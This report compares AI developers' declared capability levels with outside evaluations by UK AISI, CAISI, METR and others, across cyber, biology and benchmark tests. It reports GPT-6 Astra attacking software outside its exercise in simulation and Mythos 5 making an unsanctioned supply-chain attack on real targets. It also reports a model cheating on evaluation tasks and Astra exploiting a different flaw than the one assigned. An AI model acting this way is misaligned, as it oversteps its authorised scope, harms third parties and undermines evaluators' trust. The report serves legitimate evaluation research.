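- UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

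Because of the router fault, the models beat a weaker network than the one UK AISI had designed. Their successes are still sound, since companies also misconfigure routers. The NCSC said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

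Active defenders can lower an AI attacker's success rate a great deal. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time against networks that did not respond, and 0–55% of the time after the researchers added AI defenders. A score on an undefended network may therefore greatly overstate the danger to a defended one, though success rates as high as 55% are still concerning.

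Biology also requires laboratory work, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, and the staff who graded the samples did not know who had used AI.

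Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

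Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants may also have benefited less from the models than an expert would. Two in five never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

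A later review of the participants' chats and notebooks weakens the case that novices mainly lacked practical skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for a cloning task, and only 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 people had used a plan that could work. The success rate at the hands-on stage might therefore be 41% rather than 21%. They traced some of the bad plans to mistakes that mid-2025 models made and 2026 models no longer make.

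UK AISI has also reported a much larger effect on planning. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both findings can be right, because writing a good plan and carrying it out are different skills.

The trial shows that a high score on biology questions is not enough to declare that a model has reached a threshold such as CB-1. The trial also can't support a "not reached" declaration for today's models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

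### Whether the tested model is the released one

Even a perfect test applies only to the checkpoint the tester had. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the public version has stricter safeguards. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not describe the public product; the versions it tested had their cyber safeguards disabled. The results could still be good evidence of the released model's underlying ability if its trained parameters are the same as those of the tested version.

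A *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, could show whether the tested model and the released model have the same parameters. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. The developer would calculate the hash of the model's parameters when testing begins and again on the servers that customers use, and matching codes would mean that the parameters are identical.

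Even if the hashes match, someone has to verify that the developer calculated its hash from the files that answered the tester's questions, which may require access inside the company. The hash of the parameters also doesn't cover the filters, tools, instructions or computing budget used with the model. A mismatch doesn't show that anything important has changed. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but may barely affect the model's abilities.

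A retest after release checks whether the product behaves like the model in the original test. CAISI's voluntary agreements already allow for such retests. A retest can detect a gain in ability made after the first test, but it cannot easily detect a small one, since telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one already takes dozens of runs. A retest meant to measure ability also has to use a model with its safeguards off.

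Using both methods would be better than using either alone, because a matching hash is strong evidence of identity and a retest can show how much a mismatch matters. The finding would still need an expiry condition, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.

### Acting on an inconclusive result

Supporters of government testing can accept all these limits and still argue that a developer or government must act on evidence that falls short of proof. A developer can leave a safety margin by setting a warning threshold well below the dangerous level of capability and adding safeguards when a model reaches it, without waiting for a full demonstration of that capability.

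The margin between the alarm level and the dangerous level has to be larger than what the test is likely to miss. When UK AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' time horizon became about seven times as long. An alarm set at half the dangerous level would have been far too close to it. In biology, developers have no agreed scale for measuring this margin, so they have to rely more on judgment.

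Forecasts can help testers decide when to retest a model, but recent cyber forecasts have been poor and have tended to underestimate progress. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every eight months, and three months later it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. A forecast is therefore a reasonable basis for setting an expiry date for a "not reached" finding, but a weak basis for declaring that a particular model is still safe.

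Stronger elicitation reduces the margin a tester needs. The computing cost isn't prohibitive for many cyber tests. At $10 a run, 59 attempts at each of the 71 hacking puzzles in UK AISI's suite would cost about $42,000. Staff and access time are probably harder to find. Elicitation also has no natural stopping point, because success rates on these tasks rise by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in its attack simulations.

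A developer can also declare that it "cannot rule out" an ability, as OpenAI did with Astra before placing it at Critical. This seems the right response to a worrying but inconclusive result, because customers are protected without waiting for proof. But a company that used the phrase for every model would tell governments nothing about which ones deserved attention. The declaration would be more useful if the developer also stated which results caused the concern and what further evidence would remove it.

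### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement would disappear if developers made declarations that a test could contradict. No test result would clearly contradict a claim that a model does not "significantly help" novices. A developer could instead declare that "with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per run, this checkpoint succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts at these tasks," which a success rate of 5% or more would contradict. The tasks would still need to represent the danger, but the tester and the developer could argue about that before anyone knew the score.

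UK AISI is working on *minimum informative budgets*, which would specify how much computing power a model must be given before its failure on a test means much. Testers would raise the budget until further increases no longer helped the model solve harder tasks. By this standard, many cyber tests in 2026 stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on UK AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million.

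For biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models, better training in how to use them and many more people. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, the trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times the size of the original, and the models might be out of date before the results appeared. Measuring participants' progress through each step would provide more information from fewer people.

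Retesting models that developers had declared below a threshold would give the most direct evidence of how reliable a "not reached" finding is. A second team would get several months, ten times the computing budget and permission to train the model further on the dangerous tasks. Failing to find a capability proves less than finding one, but if these teams rarely overturned a "not reached" finding, short government tests would deserve more trust than that difference suggests. If they often overturned it, developers would need much wider safety margins. UK AISI and CAISI could run these retests only with a developer's consent, whereas the European Commission could demand the access needed for an evaluation under the AI Act.

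## Cases in which declared and measured capability were compared

Few published government tests address the same claim that the developer made. The clearest comparison concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI tested in April 2026. The weights were already public, so CAISI could download them without permission, but this also means the test took place after release.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

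DeepSeek declared V4 Pro's capability as benchmark scores rather than as a danger threshold. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model scored roughly level with leading American models. CAISI (2026) interpreted those scores as placing it alongside Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time.

CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. A badly configured copy of a model can score too low, and the match made that a less likely explanation for any gap CAISI found later. The match is weaker evidence of correct setup for tasks in which the model uses tools, because scores on those tasks also depend on the harness.

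CAISI then used a suite of nine benchmarks in five fields that it had committed to in advance. Two were not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen.

| Benchmark | Public | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
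| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32%, estimated | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics competitions | Yes | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

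V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and about as well in science. It was 14 to 17 percentage points behind on the first three benchmarks in the table, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. CAISI's results are consistent with three explanations: DeepSeek may have left out tests on which its model did badly, it may have trained the model with the well-known benchmarks in mind, or the model may be worse at these kinds of tasks.

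CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put them on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task.

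V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 would therefore have about a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. The gaps in the table look smaller because benchmarks also contain tasks that are easy or very hard for all three models. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier.

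This result was worse than DeepSeek had declared, but how much worse depends on what counts as its declaration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own paper, according to which V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The discrepancy is between two and five months when measured against that sentence, and about six months when measured against DeepSeek's charts, as CAISI read them. The sentence seems the fairer basis because it is what DeepSeek actually claimed, and on that basis DeepSeek moderately overstated its model's capability.

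The eight-month lag is also open to doubt. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so a single hacking benchmark made up a fifth of the total, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the puzzles. More weight on mathematics and science would have shortened the lag. Committing to the benchmarks in advance prevented CAISI from choosing them by their results, but it doesn't justify the weights. DeepSeek also can't check PortBench for faults, because CAISI keeps it secret.

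CAISI also set small token budgets: 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The weighting counts a model's output in full and its input at a discount. UK AISI has found that hacking scores keep rising far beyond such limits, so CAISI's figures probably understate what all these models can do. Using the same budget for each model makes the ranking fairer, but the order could change if one model makes better use of extra tokens. A budget in dollars might also have helped V4 Pro. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model nearest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

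CAISI did not test V4 Pro against a danger threshold, and DeepSeek had not declared one. A score of 32% on hacking puzzles doesn't show whether the model could break into a defended network, and the evaluation did not cover weapons.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and put its ability roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. The company published no benchmark results for hacking or safeguards.

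For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran a compressed version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. For mathematics questions, they used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outsider who didn't know about the prompt could have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its scores.

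CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but not that it was close to Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which was released six months earlier. A low score on PortBench doesn't refute a claim about "standard" benchmarks, but most people who read that a model is almost as good as Opus 4.8 will expect this to hold for programming tasks that the developer didn't choose.

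The hacking results matter more for safety. CAISI used the same puzzles as for V4 Pro and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

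CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI ran its own tests and reached a compatible estimate, that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Z.ai had declared nothing about hacking ability, so neither result contradicted it. Anyone relying on Z.ai's benchmark results would not have learned that people could now download a model with roughly the hacking ability of a leading closed model from four months earlier.

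GLM-5.2's safeguards gave little protection. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused to work on an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks, and users who run it themselves can remove its refusals. CAISI also asked sensitive biology questions, but it graded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. It therefore did not measure GLM-5.2's ability to help with a weapon.

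Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, though neither institute had the power to make it do so.

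The institutes compared Kimi K3 with other models and did not discuss any claim by Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It completed UK AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten runs. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench.

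The joint report's 24% for GLM-5.2 is also higher than the 21.4% CAISI published on 8 July, and the report doesn't explain the change. The difference is small, but it shows that a government's figure for a model can also change from one report to the next.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

Closed models are harder to compare because testers need the developer's help. According to UK AISI, the British and American AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to run joint tests and share access to models. They published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. These tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model with the developer's consent. UK AISI's short summaries don't compare the results with any thresholds the developers had declared.

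GPT-6 Astra allows a closer comparison because OpenAI declared a specific danger level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The strongest evidence OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives for placing the model at Critical comes from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It gained full control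 of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

OpenAI puts less trust in Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled another known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

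The system card's chapter on cybersecurity contains one outside test of capability, by the security company Irregular. Most of the test's evidence comes from FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on current commercial software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the tasks have no planted flaw or prepared route to the goal. Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a user without a password read and change data in a widely used system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks.

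Irregular's findings support OpenAI's declaration only in part. OpenAI's definition of Critical can be met in two ways, but both require success against hardened systems, which Irregular did not observe. The failed attempts don't refute the declaration, since "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than OpenAI's and another method might have worked. The decisive evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which has withheld the names of the products Astra attacked because their makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't verify the central result.

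Two hardened targets are also fewer than the "many" in the first route of the definition, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it got from two to "many". If it declared the model Critical too early, that is a safer error than declaring it too late, because the model gets more protection than it needs.

In August, before the designation, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities. UK AISI later reported that Astra could take over the Zero Energy network, but the network was undefended and partly misconfigured.

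UK AISI contributed a test of Astra's behaviour to the system card. The testers gave the model very difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would attack software projects outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the response to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

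On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. These tests don't establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do and UK AISI measured what Astra does without being asked. An attack that succeeded in a simulation might have failed against real software.

The results do bear on another of OpenAI's claims, made at release, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of OpenAI's evidence was a replay of about 54,000 coding tasks by its own employees, in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found the opposite ranking. Both findings can be right, because ordinary coding gives a model little reason to attack anyone, while a nearly impossible hacking exercise gives it more. A more capable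 model may also complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt and abandon. OpenAI's claim was still too broad, because it didn't hold in the situation where a breach would be most serious.

Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected its behaviour. A model that attacks only fake targets would be less worrying, but agents running on another developer's model have acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this happened in one of the institute's own cyber tests, where the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. UK AISI later identified the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the action as an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

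OpenAI did not place Astra at Critical in biology, a level that relates to experts trying to make a novel pathogen. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional warning thresholds on all four of the company's current tests for Critical. It came fairly close on one, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, with a correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says such thresholds are difficult to set and expects to change them.

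The non-profit SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra, including one trained not to refuse. Astra had the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of a virology test, scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens, and did worse on a fourth test. The two checkpoints were the first models SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within its time and computing limits. These results don't contradict OpenAI's declaration, but none corresponds directly to the Critical level. For AI self-improvement, the system card contains only OpenAI's own tests.

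### Outside checks of Anthropic's declarations

Governments have published more about the hacking ability of Anthropic's models than about their ability to help with weapons. CAISI and UK AISI both tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its large gain in capabilities. CAISI tested a version with the filters around the model switched off but its trained refusals still active.

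Their results all show a large gain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed an average of 68.6% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 48.6% for Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public, passed 71.4%. On CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles, by a margin that chance could explain, and Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench. The two companies thus made different release decisions about models with similar scores on some tests. Measurement can confirm that Mythos Preview was a big improvement over earlier Claude models, but not that withholding it was necessary.

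Outside evidence on CB-1 and CB-2, Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, is much harder to find. CAISI's published biology results for Claude models come from the same test it gave GLM-5.2. That test doesn't grade accuracy, and CAISI ran it with the public safeguards on. The results can help judge the safeguards but not the underlying model's knowledge.

UK AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes two recent studies of AI in biology, but the list presents neither as a check of an Anthropic threshold. Confirmation may exist in private. If UK AISI or CAISI has reached its own view on CB-2, publishing even a one-line conclusion would be useful because Anthropic was so uncertain about Mythos 5.

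The most informative outside check of an Anthropic threshold remains METR's investigation inside the company, which concerned AI-assisted research, not weapons.

### How often the declaration matched

Six claims have an outside result close enough for comparison.

| Developer's claim | Outside result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: V4 Pro is 3 to 6 months behind the frontier | CAISI: about 8 months | Overstated |
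| Z.ai: GLM-5.2 is the strongest open model for coding | CAISI: probably true | Matched |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.2 is between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | CAISI: below Opus 4.6 on a non-public software test | Overstated, though on different benchmarks |
| OpenAI: Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Irregular: new attacks on real products, none on fully hardened targets | Partly supported |
| OpenAI: Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI: more unsanctioned attacks in simulation | Contradicted in that setting |
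| Anthropic: AI is not yet doubling the pace of its research | METR: plausible that its models had crossed the threshold | Possibly understated |

Five of these claims are about capability. Developers overstated capability in two, possibly understated it in one, and matched the measured level in one. The evidence on the fifth, about Astra's Critical level, is incomplete. Developers' individual benchmark scores matched independent tests more often. CAISI reproduced all three of the scores it reported trying to repeat for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

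The two overstatements came from companies promoting open-weight models, and overstatement mostly just disappoints users. Understatement is more dangerous, and the only case that suggests it was found because METR could read internal documents. Z.ai said nothing about hacking, which is closer to understatement but doesn't count as a false claim.

Six claims are too few to show how reliable developers are, and they are not a random sample. Most of what CAISI has found in its more than 40 evaluations is not public. Its published reports on individual models in the past year include four on Chinese models: V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and, earlier, Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model. A US agency has a political reason to publish results that rank Chinese models below American ones, and a commercial reason not to publish results about American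 companies that lend it unreleased models. The published measurements can't show that Chinese developers exaggerate more than American ones, though the measurements themselves may be sound. There were also reports in June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing.

The public often learns of outside test results for closed models from the developer's system card, and the developer decides what goes into it. OpenAI included the failures against hardened targets that Irregular reported and UK AISI's finding about unsanctioned attacks, though neither was favorable to the company. A developer whose outside testers found a model more dangerous than declared would have a much stronger reason to omit the result, or to change the declaration before anyone could see that the two differed.

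## Whether results from different countries can be compared

One government may report that a model is dangerous while another finds no problem, and both may be right. They may have tested for different things, set different thresholds or run the same test in different ways. The table compares seven jurisdictions on these three points. Neither Japan nor Singapore appears to have published a capability threshold for frontier models, so their rows describe what their AI safety institutes did in joint exercises with other countries.

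| Jurisdiction | What is tested | Where the threshold lies | How the test is run |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hacking and other national security risks | The NSA's threshold for hacking is classified; CAISI publishes no pass mark | Classified tests at the NSA; benchmarks with fixed token budgets at CAISI |
| United Kingdom | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | No public pass mark | Simulated networks, red-teaming and uplift studies, often with large token budgets |
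| European Union | Large-scale risks, including weapons, hacking and loss of control | Duties start at 10^25 training operations; each developer sets its own risk tiers | Developers and outside evaluators test; the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
| China | Mainly what a model says, in 31 risk categories | At least 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusing too little or too much | The company samples its own question bank with safeguards on; officials add questions |
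| South Korea | Risks that the developer identifies in very large models | Duties start at 10^26 training operations | The developer assesses; the ministry can investigate |
| Japan | Safeguards in Japanese, such as those on privacy and crime | None published | Translated questions, graded by people and an AI judge |
| Singapore | Fraud, data leaks and safeguards in several languages | None published | Open-source test software, with people and AI judges as graders |

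The tests differ most in what they measure. China's pass mark is a minimum percentage of acceptable answers, while UK AISI's success rates can measure how often a model breaks into networks. The same model could score 95% on both, but no statistical adjustment would convert one score into the other.

Thresholds can differ even when governments measure the same thing. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and below South Korea's, though it is equally capable in both places. Officials can see why these two results differ, but they can't explain a difference that involves the NSA's threshold for hacking, because that threshold is secret.

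For tests of content, national law can change which answer is correct. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* meant to test whether a model would help with misuse. Canada's institute judged the answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. The same prompt could be a valid test in a country with a longer copyright term.

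Britain and the United States are best placed to compare results, because both test for hacking and have examined some of the same models, but they have not always run the same tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in their 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Institutes can test more by dividing the work than by repeating it, but the results then don't show whether both would have given the model the same score.

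### How far method alone can move a score

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles, using two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Changing only the harness raised the score by 37 points, to 99.9%. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what a model keeps in view during a long task.

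ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair basis for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should give more weight to the result from the better harness, because a capable attacker would use the best harness available. If one country reported the Standard score and another reported the higher one, their officials could disagree about Astra's ability even if they agreed on all the facts.

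A scoring rule can matter even more. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave about 71 hours. Two testers who scored cheating differently could therefore get results that differ by a factor of 24 from the same logs. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

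Neither rule for scoring cheating is clearly right, since cheating can require a skill that an attacker would value. Testers can at least publish the score under each rule, as METR did, so that another country can use the score that matches its own rule.

Smaller differences in how evaluators run or score the same test are easier to miss. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it thinks is likely due to its instructions to the model, its harness and its token budget. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, CAISI reports the average across tasks, while the official score combines the tasks differently. CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore cannot be compared directly with another model's official score.

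### Three joint exercises and what they standardised

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. Groups of members have run three joint exercises, the last in two parts.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025: fraud and data leaks | July 2025: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU and Australia |
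| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, not named | Two open models, not named |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests in five categories | 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools | 40 harder and 79 easier hacking puzzles |
| Disagreement | Minor differences in method could affect results | AI judge and people differed on up to 18.9% of answers | AI judges and people differed on 15–41% of tasks | Effects of settings, not of institutes |

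Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the first exercise was meant to help members learn how to run a test together. They used three benchmarks, although they thought two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. Experts met weekly, and each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that small differences in method were among the issues the exercise raised. The institutes finished with a list of things they still had to standardise.

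In the second exercise, nine institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. Each institute then had people check the answers in its own languages, and on average they judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, was the weakest category, especially outside English.

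An AI judge graded the same answers and disagreed with human graders most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In many of these cases, the model gave a warning and then harmful information anyway, and the judge graded the answer as acceptable because of the warning. A country that relied on the AI judge could therefore report the same model as safer than a country that used human graders would. The institutes shared an annotation guide and a scoring tool, and added a "not applicable" label for answers that were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

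*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested models as agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, an agent might have to post tweets from a file that included one containing a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user. The two models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks.

Grading was harder than in the earlier exercise. One AI judge disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked every result as a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to use "not applicable". The summary figures also differ between the institutes' chapters. The Canadian chapter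 gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1%, and the French chapter as 60%.

The Canadian institute also found that a better safety score can hide a lack of ability. One model's pass rate on the data-leak tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The institute suspects that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools failed much more often there. It expects the model's safety in Farsi to fall as its skill improves. Someone who compared only the two pass rates would conclude that the model's safeguards work better in Farsi.

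In the part on hacking, the three institutes first agreed on a common set-up of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and the same level of randomness. Each then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. Neither removing a single tool nor asking the model to reason step by step made a significant difference, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

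Randomness was the exception. When the institutes raised it from the lowest to the highest level they tried, one model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%, while the other model was much less affected. Seah and colleagues identify the more affected model as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their summary. The detailed results are more likely to be right because they include the figures.

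These findings suggest that small differences in set-up have little effect on results, but only for the two models in the exercise. UK AISI has since found that newer models make good use of much larger token budgets, so the token budget can greatly affect results a year after it hardly mattered in 2025. The wide uncertainty in the results may also have hidden some real effects.

Faults in the test environment can also create differences. Logs contained signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file, in up to 40% of one model's failed attempts. The instructions for one puzzle said to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A country that had corrected the file name would have recorded a higher score for the same model.

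No fourth exercise appears to have followed by early December 2026. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July was not designed to compare the two institutes. Network members have concentrated on writing guidance. After a meeting in December 2025, they listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* adds that members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be or what information evaluators should share.

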